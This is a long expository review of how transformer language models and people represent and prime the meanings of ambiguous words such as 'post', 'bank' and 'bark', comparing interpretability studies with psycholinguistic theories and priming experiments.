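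In English, every model they tested had a positive score in its best layer, from about 8 degrees to 25. These were the best results in each family:

| Model | Best layer | Score in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large (no causal mask) | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 of 28 | 15.1 |

This is good evidence for the third premise, at least in those layers. The vectors for two uses of a homonym tend to point in more similar directions when the uses share a meaning. No single depth was best across the model families, and larger models had little or no advantage within the Llama and Qwen families. DeBERTa-v3-large scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B with about a twentieth of the parameters. One likely reason is that DeBERTa has no causal mask, so it can also use cues that come after the word. Scores for Chinese homonyms were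 lower, with a maximum of 10.6.

Part of the separation is grammatical. In half of the homonyms, the two meanings were different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb, and these homonyms nearly always scored higher than those whose meanings were the same part of speech. "Post" the job and "post" the mail are both nouns, so the average score probably overstates how well models separate those two meanings. Ma and colleagues also did not hold the word's position or its neighbouring words constant, and their baselines can correct for that only on average.

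Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, asked how large the effect of meaning is next to the effect of the word itself. They used 407 English nouns and verbs from a collection of text in which people had labelled each word's sense, and compared four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" the lender, twice | "bank" the lender and "bank" the riverside |
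| **Different words** | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared the intermediate values inside the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers treat as the model's individual "neurons", rather than the running vectors.

In every model, similarity was highest when both word and meaning matched and lowest when neither did. Matching the word alone produced more similarity than matching the meaning alone. In Llama-2-70B, for example, two different senses of one word had an average similarity of 0.117, compared with 0.076 for synonyms. Ait Hou and Hwa expressed the imbalance as a ratio:

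R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both − neither)

A value of 1 would mean that word form accounts for all the similarity, and 0 that word form and meaning matter equally. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form mattered more than meaning throughout, but by a smaller margin in deeper layers.

This is compatible with the explanation of priming. A chatbot responding to "post" receives the same word whether or not it has read the accountancy sentence, so word form cannot produce the difference. But it does mean that much of the vector at "post" represents only which word it is, and the part that represents sense could be small. In most of the models the researchers checked, fewer than 1% of neurons had average values for two senses of a word that differed by more than two standard deviations.

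### Ambiguous words layer by layer

Scott and colleagues related the vectors of ambiguous words to the predictions models make from them. They studied GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). Depending on the model, they used 156 to 167 homonyms and 86 to 94 polysemes that had gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse".

In every layer they measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two sentences. They also estimated what the model would predict next if it stopped at that layer. To do this they used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer. They compared the two predictions by their KL divergence,

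D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log (P(i) / Q(i))

where P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities of token i in the two contexts, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows large when one context makes a token likely that the other nearly excludes.

In the homonym results below, the divergences for Llama and Qwen are ranks between 0 and 1, because some of the raw values were too extreme to average.

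| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Divergence: early, middle, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 2.1, 10.7, 16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

In all three models, the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together again in the late layers, while the predictions kept diverging. In Qwen, the distance rose again in the last layer. Polysemes showed much the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late vectors still distinguish the two meanings, but in a form that cosine similarity largely doesn't measure.

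#### Cues that come after the word

Some of the sentences cannot test this because the cue comes after the ambiguous word, where the causal mask hides it. The pair about the muddy riverbank and the bank deposit stayed in the set for all three models, although the distance between its vectors for "bank" reflects only the openings "The" and "I need to go to the". Nothing in the first opening suggests a riverside, though the second may suggest a building.

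In a few pairs, the two sentences are identical up to and including the ambiguous word, so the distance between its vectors must be exactly zero in every layer. For example, one pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", and two of the sentences with "crane" both begin "The crane". Scott and colleagues kept only pairs that led to clearly different next-word predictions, so they must have checked these predictions at some later position, such as the end of the sentence. A handful of zeros would lower the averages without producing a rise and fall. Sentences like the one about the muddy bank are a bigger problem because they add distances that have little to do with the intended meaning.

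#### The missing same-sense pairs

The study has no pairs that use a word twice in the same sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the distance between a word's two vectors in reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but only in Llama. The median distances were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19 in the early, middle and late layers, well below the 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 for homonyms.

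This means word order and position can't fully explain the larger distance for homonyms. But the two sentences in a control pair share most of their words, while the two sentences containing "bank" share hardly any, so the larger distance could come from the different vocabulary as easily as from the different meanings. Two unrelated sentences that both mention a riverbank, with the cue before the word, would have been a better control.

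The control distances also follow the same pattern as the homonym distances, doubling from the early to the middle layers and then shrinking a little, even though most of the words in these sentences are not used in two senses. Ait Hou and Hwa found a similar pattern inside the feed-forward blocks. In all four of their conditions, including pairs of unrelated words, similarity was high in the early layers, lowest in the middle and partly restored at the end. The rise and fall in distance may therefore be a general feature of how vectors change from layer to layer, not specific to ambiguity.

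#### Whether the late convergence is real

Scott and colleagues did not correct their distances for the narrow cone. They argue that this should not matter, because other researchers found that the cone is tightest in the middle layers of models with a causal mask. A tight cone makes distances smaller, so it would hide a peak there instead of creating one.

That argument does not fit GPT-2 well, because the late convergence there probably comes from how distance was measured. Ethayarajh found that the similarity of random words in GPT-2 rises steeply from layer 8 to layer 12, so the distance between almost any two words would shrink in those layers. Ma and colleagues, who did correct for the cone and included same-sense pairs, found that the separation between meanings grew towards the higher layers in all four sizes of GPT-2 and peaked in the last layer in the two largest.

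In Llama and Qwen, by contrast, Ma and colleagues' corrected score also declined after an early or middle peak, so the two senses probably do become harder to tell apart by direction in these models. The two teams still found the peak in different places. In Llama-3.2-3B, which both used, the corrected score was highest around layer 6, which Scott and colleagues count as an early layer. Neither team standardised the vectors, so rogue dimensions could have affected both sets of results.

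### From vectors to predictions

Two vectors can become more similar while the predictions made from them become more different, because cosine similarity depends on every number in the vectors and the output step can depend on only a few. For example, the invented vectors for "post", (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), have a cosine similarity of 0.99. Suppose the output step multiplies the first number by 5 to get a score for "work", multiplies the second by 5 to get a score for "letter", and doesn't use the third. If these are the only two possible answers, softmax gives "work" a probability of 99.3% for the first vector and 0.7% for the second.

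*Characterizing stable regions* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) suggests another possible reason why the distance between vectors may not track meaning. It reports that a transformer's running vectors have regions where small changes hardly affect the output, separated by boundaries where the output changes sharply. These regions seem to line up with differences in meaning. If this also holds for ambiguous words, the vectors for two uses of "bank" could be close together but lead to very different predictions because a boundary runs between them.

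#### What activation patching adds

To test whether the differences between vectors affect the output, Scott and colleagues took the vector at the ambiguous word in one sentence and patched it into the same position and layer in the other. They then counted how many of the ten most probable next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector.

In each pair for this experiment, the ambiguous word is at the same position in both sentences, which removes one objection to the distance measurements. Unlike the pair about money and fishing, most pairs in the full list have different words before the ambiguous word, as in "The metal can holds tomato soup" and "Yes I can help you now".

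In GPT-2, patching an early layer gave an average match of about 34%, a middle layer 78% and a late layer 97%. Llama and Qwen reached about 95% in the late layers. The early-layer figures may reflect almost no effect, because the researchers included pairs whose top ten tokens overlapped by up to 40% before patching.

The late-layer figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the vector near the last layer determines nearly everything about the next-token prediction at its position. Replacing it would replace the prediction for any word, ambiguous or not. The middle-layer figures are more informative because the model could still have drawn on the original sentence in the remaining layers, yet its predictions mostly followed the inserted vector. This suggests that the vector contained most of what the model needed to predict the next word by the middle layers.

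That content could be the word's part of speech rather than its sense. In "The metal can", "can" is a noun, and in "Yes I can" it is an auxiliary verb. Grammar alone makes different words likely to follow, and patching transfers grammatical information along with everything else in the vector. Many of the other pairs also combine a noun with a verb, including those for "book", "bowl" and "charge". A stricter experiment would use only pairs with the same part of speech and add same-sense pairs to measure how much the predictions change when only the surrounding words differ.

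#### Switching off layers and neurons

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the running vectors in one layer to zero and measured how much this reduced the difference between the two contexts in later layers. In GPT-2, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all of the distance between the vectors, while zeroing a late one removed about 10%. Qwen showed a similar pattern, losing nearly all of the distance when they zeroed layers up to about layer 30. In Llama, the distance fell by only 4 to 14%, but the divergence between predictions fell by 95% or more whichever layer they zeroed.

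They could not explain this pattern by the models' designs, since Llama and Qwen share more features with each other than with GPT-2. The experiment also does not isolate the word's sense, because setting a whole vector to zero also removes the word's identity, its grammar and the topic of the sentence. The experiment can identify layers that a model depends on, but not where the model represents meaning.

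Before making a more selective intervention, Ait Hou and Hwa used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values, to see which neurons contain information about sense. With the most sense-selective neurons in GPT-2, the probes identified the right sense out of two 91% of the time. With neurons that responded alike to both senses, accuracy was 42%, no better than guessing. Part of this gap results from the method, because the researchers had used the sense labels to sort the neurons into groups. Accuracy with randomly chosen neurons was 69%, which is fairer evidence that information about sense is available more widely.

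A probe can show that information is present in a model, but the model might never use it. To test whether GPT-2 uses information about word sense, Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons by fixing them at their average values. They measured whether the model gave more probability to words that fitted the intended sense, such as "loan" after the financial "bank" and "shore" after the river "bank". The intact model did so 73% of the time. Ablating the sense-selective neurons lowered this rate by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for neurons that were not sense-selective. GPT-2 therefore uses at least some of the information about sense that the probes detected.

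Another of their tests gave less clear results. They ablated neurons that favoured one sense of a word and checked whether the model became worse at predicting only sentences with that sense. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Ablating neurons for the second of each word's two senses raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense, compared with 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons for the first sense raised perplexity by only 0.55 on sentences with that sense, and ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64.

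#### Measuring a shift in "post"

These results support a limited form of the third premise. Vectors for the same sense tend to be closer together, and models use some of the information that separates the senses, but differences between vectors also reflect grammar, position and the surrounding words. So the distance between two vectors for "post" would not be enough to show that one is more job-like.

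Researchers could instead look for a shift in a particular direction, from mail towards jobs. They would collect many clear uses of "post" in each sense, with the cue before the word, and standardise the vectors. In a layer that separates the two senses well, they would subtract the average mail vector from the average job vector to get this direction. They could then measure how far along it a bare "post" lies with and without the accountancy sentence before it.

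Even this direction would partly capture the topic of employment, because sentences about jobs tend to mention offices and salaries. If Cai and colleagues' control sentence, which has "job" in place of "post", moved the later "post" just as far, the shift would come from the topic and not from the earlier use of the word. Researchers could test whether the shift affects the answer by removing only the part of the vector along this direction and checking whether "work" becomes less likely.

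## Are a word's meanings separate items or points on a continuum?

When we measure how far "post" has moved from mail towards jobs, we assume that a word can have a meaning between the two. The usual description of word-meaning priming in people doesn't require this assumption, because a person who hears "post" settles on the job or the mail, and a recent use changes the chance of each. Cai and colleagues' explanation relies on both ideas. Its fourth premise is that the vector for "post" becomes more job-like by some amount, and its sixth is a comparison between the result and people choosing one meaning more often. Whether these ideas are compatible depends on how people and models represent a word's meanings.

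### Selection, adjustment and assignment

"Shifting a word's meaning" can refer to three things. Selection is choosing among senses that a person or model already has. Adjustment is changing one meaning by degrees to fit the context. Assignment is giving a word a meaning it did not have before.

Choosing between the riverside and lender meanings of "bank" looks like selection, since nothing is halfway between them. The lender meaning also varies, because it can refer to a company or a building, and "The bank on the corner raised its rates" seems to mean both. A reader may therefore select the financial meaning and then adjust it.

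"Line" is a harder case. *Shades of meaning* (Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives examples that include an enemy's line, a line of attack and the line that a ball has to cross. Selection needs a list of senses, and lexicographers don't agree on what to list. One comparison cited in the paper found 7, 24 and 35 meanings for the verb "make" in three dictionaries. Adjustment needs no list, but it seems a poor description of the difference between an actor's lines and a line at a bus stop, which feel like separate meanings.

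Suppose a company names its new electric scooter Strawberry, and someone who has read the announcement says "I left my strawberry charging in the hall". This is assignment, because the scooter sense did not exist to be selected before the announcement, and no small change to the idea of a fruit produces a scooter. Once people know the new sense, they can select it like any other.

A story can also greatly change how people understand a word without giving it a new meaning. Cevoli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people heard about a singing peanut that had fallen in love. Brain recordings then showed more difficulty with "The peanut was salted" than with "The peanut was in love". The word still referred to a peanut, so the story probably made an extreme adjustment to its existing meaning. When Cevoli and colleagues gave BERT the same story, its five most probable next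 words after "The peanut was" included "singing", "talking" and "dancing".

### Dictionary entries or a continuous space

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people store separate senses of a word. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, group the theories into two frameworks. In the mental dictionary framework, people have entries for words in long-term memory. In the continuity framework, a word's meaning is a position in a continuous space or a path through it, and context determines that position or path.

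The mental dictionary framework has two main versions, which treat polysemes differently. In sense enumeration, every sense has its own entry, so the senses of "chicken" in "pet chicken" and "roast chicken" are as separate as the two meanings of "bank". This handles senses whose relation follows no rule, but it requires an enormous number of entries. Core representation accounts keep separate entries for homonyms but give related senses a single core, from which people derive each sense as they need it. In the best-known version, "bake" always means a change of state, and its object determines whether the baking also creates something, as it does with a cake but not with a potato. Supporters argue that a shared core requires fewer entries and explains why so many animal names can also refer to meat.

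The psychologist Jeffrey Elman argued that word meanings are continuous and are not stored as entries at all. In his account, a word is a cue that changes the state of a network, and the result depends on the state the network was already in. "Runs" therefore has a slightly different meaning in "the boy runs" and "the cheetah runs", and a more distant one in "the clock runs". His main evidence was that readers use very specific knowledge almost immediately, for example to detect a problem in "Susan used the scissors to cut the expensive wood". A short entry for "cut" could not explain this, and an entry that listed every suitable pairing of tool and material would be endless.

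Trott and Bergen call the strictest form of this view pure exemplar theory. In this theory, a "sense" is a convenient label for a group of similar uses, and homonyms differ from polysemes only in that their uses are farther apart.

Most earlier experiments could not distinguish between the two frameworks. In one, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were better at recognising "paper" when it appeared again in "shredded paper" than in "liberal paper". This could be because "liberal paper" uses a separate sense of the word, or because its meaning is just further from "wrapping paper" on a continuum.

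### Evidence for both

To separate sense boundaries from distance in meaning, Trott and Bergen used BERT to measure distance without relying on dictionaries. For 104 of the words in RAW-C, the dataset that Rivière and Trott later used, they measured the cosine distance between each word's vectors in pairs of sentences. They then used two dictionaries to determine whether each pair crossed a sense boundary.

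The participants were students, 180 in a first experiment and 187 in a second. They read a sentence such as "They liked the marinated lamb", pressed a key to indicate whether it made sense, and then did the same for another sentence with the same word, such as "They liked the friendly lamb". Trott and Bergen compared the responses to the second sentence with the predictions of five theories, including two hybrids of their own:

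| Theory | Effect of distance | Effect of a sense boundary | Larger boundary effect for homonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense enumeration | no | yes | no |
| Core representation | no | yes | yes |
| Pure exemplar | yes | no | no |
| Hybrid | yes | yes | no |
| Hybrid+ | yes | yes | yes |
| **Result** | on speed only | on speed and accuracy | not detected |

In the first experiment, people were right 89.3% of the time when the sense stayed the same, and their correct answers took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, they were right 79.9% of the time, and their correct answers took 1,159 milliseconds. The sense boundary still mattered after the researchers controlled for distance, which counts against pure exemplar theory. Greater distance also slowed people down after the researchers controlled for the boundary, which counts against both dictionary theories. The second experiment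 gave the same pattern.

Trott and Bergen conclude that people have a continuous space of meaning that sense categories distort, pulling uses of one sense together and pushing different senses apart. The simplest version they tried changes BERT's distance x by a fixed amount:

adjusted distance = x − 0.4 for the same sense, or x + 0.4 for different senses

Adding the dictionary boundary to BERT's distance raised the strength of the correlation with people's ratings of relatedness from 0.58 to 0.76. When Trott and Bergen replaced the dictionary boundary with a cutoff on BERT's distance, the correlation only reached 0.59. They infer that people's sense categories depend on something beyond the patterns of word use that BERT's distances capture. Alternatively, BERT's vectors may contain the information, but cosine distance fails to reveal it. Trott and Bergen got similar results with other models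 and measures, but a noisy measure of distance would always leave some variation in the ratings for the boundary to explain.

Their design also has a weakness that affects both findings. The two sentences differ only in the cue, and people may read "roasted" faster after "marinated" whatever noun follows, because the two adjectives are related. Pairs with an unambiguous noun, such as "marinated pork" and "roasted pork", would show how much of the effect comes from the cues. The filler pairs can't show this because at least one sentence in each was nonsense.

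Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, re-analysed the data to compare the size of the effects. Properties such as word frequency explained 11% of the variation in average response times. Adding BERT's distance raised this to 17.4%, and then adding the sense boundary raised it to 20.7%. For accuracy, the figures were 10.6%, 15.5% and 18.2%. The effects of distance and boundary overlap a good deal, and most of the variation remains unexplained.

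If patterns of word use don't fully explain the boundaries between meanings, experience of the world might help. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, had people rate from 0 to 5 how strongly they experienced what a word referred to through each of six senses and five parts of the body. "Market" had strong ratings in "fish market" and "flea market" but weak ones in "stock market" and "housing market". On the scale that differed most, the two meanings of a homonym were 1.79 points apart on average, those of a polyseme 1.37, and two uses of the same sense only about 0.9. The response times did not show this difference between homonyms and polysemes. Adding the ratings to distances from language models improved predictions of how related people judged two uses to be. Direct experience may not be the only source of such information, since GPT-4's ratings agreed reasonably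 well with the human ones.

### The geometry of ambiguous words in BERT

Trott and Bergen used BERT to measure distances between pairs of sentences, while Cevoli and colleagues studied how all of a word's uses are arranged. Psychologists had proposed that the meanings of a homonym are far apart and those of a polyseme overlap, but they had built this arrangement into their simulations. Cevoli and colleagues wanted to know whether the same arrangement would emerge in a program trained only to predict text.

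They took 641 words from earlier experiments: 259 homonyms, 140 polysemes and 242 unambiguous words. They gathered about 2.6 million passages of roughly 100 words each from a large collection of British English, ran them through the larger version of BERT, and recorded each target word's vector in the last layer. The average distance between a word's vectors was greater for both kinds of ambiguous word than for unambiguous words. But polysemes appeared to be more spread out than homonyms, the opposite of what the theory suggested, and the researchers advise against drawing strong conclusions from this. Average spread is also a crude measure, because a word with two tight, distant clusters can have the same spread as a word whose uses are scattered.

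To examine the arrangement itself, they took 500 uses each of the homonym "bark" and the polyseme "shade". They labeled the meaning of each use by translating the passages into Italian with Google Translate, since Italian has different words for the bark of a tree (*corteccia*) and the bark of a dog (*abbaio*). After they merged equivalent translations, "bark" had two meanings and "shade" had 14. Three people checked the labels.

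| | "Bark" | "Shade" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a meaning | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Similarity between meanings | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy of a classifier on new uses | 98% | 84% |

The classifier was a simple program that learned to identify a word's meaning from its vector, using labels that at least two of the people agreed on. Plots of the vectors showed two separate groups for "bark" and many overlapping ones for "shade". This matches the proposed difference between homonyms and polysemes, but it comes from only one word of each kind. The meanings of "shade" also included the verb for protecting something from the sun and the adverbial sense "a little", so grammar probably contributed to the separation. The similarities are raw cosine similarities from a late layer and have the usual faults of that measure.

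BERT dates from 2018 and has no causal mask. Ma and colleagues found that the newer models Llama and Qwen separate the meanings of homonyms, but they did not compare homonyms with polysemes. Scott and colleagues included both and found much the same pattern across layers for each. Neither result shows whether the contrast between "bark" and "shade" holds in the models behind current chatbots.

### Grindrod's combination of the rival views

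Grindrod argues that a transformer combines the continuity view with core representation. It may seem to fit the continuity view alone, because its vectors are positions in a continuous space. Trott and Bergen mainly contrast continuity with dictionary entries, whereas Grindrod contrasts it with core representation. Grindrod's argument has six steps.

1. A transformer interprets the sentences it receives, and its interpretation of a word is the word's contextual vector.
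2. Each token starts with a static vector, which is the same in every context.
3. Static vectors carry meaning as well. They have the same length as contextual vectors, and words with related meanings have similar ones.
4. The static vector therefore plays the part of a standing meaning, or core.
5. Attention changes this vector in practically every use, with no fixed limit on how, so a word can have indefinitely many readings within a region of the space.
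6. A transformer therefore has a core meaning for each word and also a continuous range of meanings.

For the third step, Grindrod lists the nearest neighbours of "horse" among BERT's static vectors, which include "dog", "cattle" and, more surprisingly, "bike". Grindrod and Grindrod later tested whether clusters of RoBERTa's static vectors also reflect five properties that psychologists measure, such as how concrete a word is and at what age people learn it. They found a wide variety of such information in the clusters. This is evidence against the idea that a transformer stores no word meanings and derives them entirely from context.

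Grindrod acknowledges that the theory has an odd consequence, which is that it treats homonyms in a way that seems more plausible for polysemes. Core representation accounts give each meaning of a homonym its own entry, but a transformer gives "rock" a single static vector, whose neighbours include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk".

The fourth step is weaker than the third. Words that span several tokens, such as "Leiden", have no static vector of their own, so later layers would have to assemble any standing meaning. Some changes to the static vector also don't come from context. In a model with a causal mask, the first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, yet each layer still revises its vector. The middle-layer vector of "post" when the word appears alone might be a better candidate for its standing meaning.

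Grindrod calls the first step a significant and controversial assumption, but he needs it to link the parts of the model to the parts of a theory of meaning. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains the main objection, which is about grounding: vectors seem to capture a word's meaning through its closeness to other words, with no connection to the things the word refers to. Grindrod replies that anyone who rejects static vectors for this reason must also reject contextual vectors, because the model makes contextual vectors from static ones. That is a fair reply to someone who accepts only one kind of vector, but it won't persuade someone who rejects both.

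He falls back on treating the transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter, even if it interprets nothing itself. He compares it to Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, which didn't describe any real city but showed how certain preferences among householders could produce segregation. A transformer could similarly show that a system can handle language even if its word meanings change with every context. Some philosophers have argued that communication would be impossible if meaning depended so heavily on context, and a working chatbot is some evidence against that claim.

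This fallback supports a claim about what is possible but doesn't show how people store meanings. Trott and Bergen's results suggest that people differ from BERT, since sense boundaries affected people in ways that BERT's distances did not predict. Grindrod mentions the hybrid theories but sets them aside. Cai and colleagues' explanation doesn't need Grindrod's first step. It requires only that the vector for "post" changes in a way related to meaning and that this change affects the answer, whether or not the model understands the word.

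### What a recent use should do

Trott and Bergen tested how easily people move from one use of a word to the next, so their results do not directly show how an earlier sentence affects a later bare word. But each theory can be extended to that case.

If people store separate senses, reading about a post in an accountancy firm should make them more likely to select the job sense of "post" later. The sense itself would stay the same, so a sentence about an ambassador's post should have the same effect. If meaning is purely continuous, the meaning of the later "post" should shift towards the particular earlier use, bringing "accountant" to mind more easily after the accountancy sentence and "embassy" more easily after the ambassador sentence. A hybrid theory predicts that reading about any job will make the job sense easier to reach later, and that reading about a similar job will help more.

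In the strict form of core representation, every use of a polyseme such as "lamb" activates the same core, so a recent use should favour neither the animal nor the meat. In a looser form, recent use makes it easier to apply the rule that turns an animal's name into a word for its meat, so reading about marinated lamb should also shift a later "chicken" towards its meat meaning.

The rise that Cai and colleagues found, from 33% to 53%, is compatible with both selection and adjustment. Under selection, if 100 conversations each ended with a bare "post", the vector might be clearly job-like in 33 of them without priming and in 53 with it. Under adjustment, priming might move all 100 vectors a little towards jobs, raising each conversation's chance of a job-related answer from 33% to 53%. The change could be small. If "work" and "letter" were the only possible answers, raising the score of "work"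 by 0.83 relative to "letter" before softmax would be enough.

Repeated sampling could show whether priming works by selection or by adjustment. When a model processes the same text twice, the vector at "post" is the same apart from tiny rounding differences, and chance enters only when software picks the answer from the final probabilities. Researchers could therefore save each conversation just before the answer and draw 20 answers from it. If priming works by selection, most conversations should give nearly all job answers or nearly all mail answers, and priming should change how many conversations fall into each group. If it works by adjustment, individual conversations should give a mixture of both, with more job answers after priming.

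## Word-meaning priming in people

The last premise of Cai and colleagues' explanation is a comparison between a chatbot and people. To judge that comparison, we need to know how large the effect of recent use is in people, how long it lasts, and whether it depends on the word itself or only on its topic.

Psychologists measure word-meaning priming by how much more often people give an ambiguous word a certain meaning if they have recently encountered the word with that meaning. If 28% of answers to "post" concern jobs after the accountancy sentence and 20% do without it, the priming effect is the difference of 8 percentage points. Some researchers instead report the relative increase, here 40%.

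### Three similar effects

A related word can favour one meaning of an ambiguous word, an effect psychologists call semantic priming. Someone who has just heard "job" may more readily take "post" to mean employment. The ambiguous word itself need not have appeared earlier, and the effect usually fades within seconds or a few minutes.

The current sentence also influences which meaning people choose. The standard account of this influence is the reordered access model, which Duffy, Morris and Rayner proposed in 1988. According to the summary in *The relationship between sentence comprehension and lexical-semantic retuning* (Gilbert, Davis and colleagues, 2021), people who meet an ambiguous word activate several of its meanings at once and then quickly select one. How active each meaning becomes at first depends on how common it is and how well it fits the context.

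The model explains why people read "spade" at normal speed in "The gardener picked up a spade" but more slowly in "The gambler picked up a spade". "Gambler" makes the card meaning more active, but the tool meaning is more common and becomes active anyway, so the two compete. If the context before the word is neutral, as in "He picked up the spade but was hoping for the ace of diamonds", most readers choose the tool meaning and have to revise it later.

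The model accounts for how often people have met each meaning over a lifetime and for the current context, but not for what they read ten minutes ago. Rodd, Cai and colleagues (2016) illustrate this in *The impact of recent and long-term experience on access to word meanings* with a conversation about cards. In the model, the topic makes the card meaning of "spade" easier to reach, by the same amount whether or not anyone has already said "spade".

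The remaining effect, plain repetition, makes people recognise a word faster the second time they meet it, and on some tasks this advantage lasts for days. But faster recognition of "spade" should help with the tool meaning as much as the card meaning, so it can't explain a shift from one to the other.

Early experiments could not easily separate these effects. *The activation—selection model of meaning* describes a typical result: people who have decided that "seal" is related to "dolphin" later find it easier to decide that "seal" is related to "walrus". The animal meaning of "seal" may have become easier to reach, but semantic priming could produce the same benefit after a short delay, because dolphins and walruses are also related.

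### The standard experiment and its control

Rodd, Lopez Cutrin and colleagues developed the standard procedure in 2013. People heard sentences that each used an ambiguous word in one clear meaning, such as a sentence about footballers and their adoring fans. They then did an unrelated task, remembering strings of digits. About 20 minutes after the sentence, they heard "fan" on its own in a word-association test. The response "sports" counted as matching the meaning in the sentence, and "cooling" as matching the other meaning.

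Researchers now usually take several precautions in such experiments. The sentences mostly use the word's subordinate meaning, and the cue to that meaning usually comes before the word. Each person hears sentences for only some of the words, and the remaining words provide the baseline. The researchers rotate the words between groups, so that each word is primed for some people and unprimed for others. The people who classify the answers do not know which words were primed.

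In the 2013 study, the earlier sentence raised the number of matching answers by 30 to 40%. Gaskell (2024), in *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of research on word learning, puts the increase at about 7 percentage points. The increase depended on how common the meaning was, and dominant meanings hardly changed. Very rare meanings had the largest relative increase, from about 2% of answers to 10%, while moderately subordinate ones gained the most percentage points, rising from 26% to 40%.

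In another experiment in the same study, some people heard the synonym "job" in place of "post", the same kind of control that Cai and colleagues later used with the chatbots. Three minutes after hearing "job", they were more likely than usual to give a job-related answer to "post". After 20 minutes this effect had gone, but the effect of hearing "post" itself remained.

The lasting effect therefore seems to depend on the word itself and not only on its topic, but later evidence makes this conclusion less certain. Gaskell describes three experiments with words that are not homonyms, such as "balloon". People heard about an entertainer who inhaled gas from a balloon to make her voice squeaky, and about 20 minutes later they were more likely to associate "balloon" with ideas from that sentence. The effect also appeared when "vessel" replaced "balloon" in the sentence. Gaskell suggests that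 people quickly forget the exact words of a sentence, so the effect can spread to closely related words. Another possibility is that listeners thought of a balloon anyway, since few other vessels hold gas that people inhale for fun. By contrast, a sentence about accepting a job is less likely to bring the word "post" to mind.

### How quickly the effect fades

To test priming outside the laboratory, Rodd and colleagues used *The Human Zoo*, a psychology programme on BBC Radio 4. Two well-known presenters read out four short paragraphs about fictional characters. The paragraphs contained 28 ambiguous words, mostly in their less common meanings. Half of the words appeared once and half twice. Listeners were then asked to visit a website, but were not told on air that it was connected to the paragraphs. On the website, they heard each word alone and typed an associated word. Afterwards they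 indicated which meaning they had been thinking of.

The main analysis included 1,800 people. The 392 who had not heard the programme served as the baseline, and 31.7% of their answers matched the meanings used in the paragraphs. Answers from the 974 listeners who took the test on the same day matched significantly more often. The 289 who took it the next day and the 145 who waited longer did not differ reliably from the baseline.

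Among the same-day listeners, priming declined with both delay and age. The researchers fitted this equation:

priming = 8.5 − 0.75 × ln(t) − 0.065 × age

Here t is the delay in minutes, ln is the natural logarithm, and the result is in percentage points. After 13 minutes, the equation gives 5.3 points for a 20-year-old and 2.0 for a 70-year-old. The result falls by about half a point each time the delay doubles, so most of the loss comes early.

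The paper also reports an effect of 6.2 points after six minutes, which is hard to reconcile with its equation. For a listener aged 52, the volunteers' average age, the equation gives only 3.8 points after six minutes and 1.2 after three hours. Delay also explained just 2% of the variation between listeners, so the equation describes an average trend and is little use for predicting any one person's result.

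Listeners chose when to take the test, and those who waited may have paid less attention to the programme. Rodd and colleagues therefore set the delays themselves in a laboratory experiment with 88 ambiguous words, and analysed data from 40 people.

| Time since the sentence | Answers that matched its meaning |
|---|---|
| No earlier sentence | 20% |
| 1 minute | 35% |
| 20 minutes | 28% |
| 40 minutes | 28% |

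Priming fell by about half in the first 20 minutes and then stayed level. Some of the early loss may be semantic priming fading, because the synonym experiment showed that a related word can still have an effect after three minutes. If so, priming from the word itself may fade less steeply than the overall effect.

### Rowers and gamers

Some people regularly use common words with unusual meanings. For rowers, "feather" and "square" refer to positions of the oar, and a "crab" is a mistake in which the water pulls the blade down. Rodd and colleagues gave rowers a word-association test, telling them that the study was about exercise and memory. The rowers gave rowing-related answers to 29.3% of the rowing words they knew, compared with 0.7% for non-rowers. Those who had rowed for more years gave more of these answers, but how recently they had rowed made no clear difference in this first group.

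The researchers then asked a second group, of 126 rowers, to list every outing in the past week. Those who had rowed that day gave rowing-related answers 24% of the time, compared with 11% for the others, although they had typically rowed about eight hours earlier. Rowing only on the previous day had no detectable effect, but that group had just eight people.

This effect lasted much longer than that of one or two mentions on the radio, perhaps because the rowers heard the same words many times during training. But nobody recorded what they heard, so a morning on the river might instead have made all rowing-related meanings easier to bring to mind, including those of words nobody used. The researchers consider this unlikely because semantic priming does not normally last for hours.

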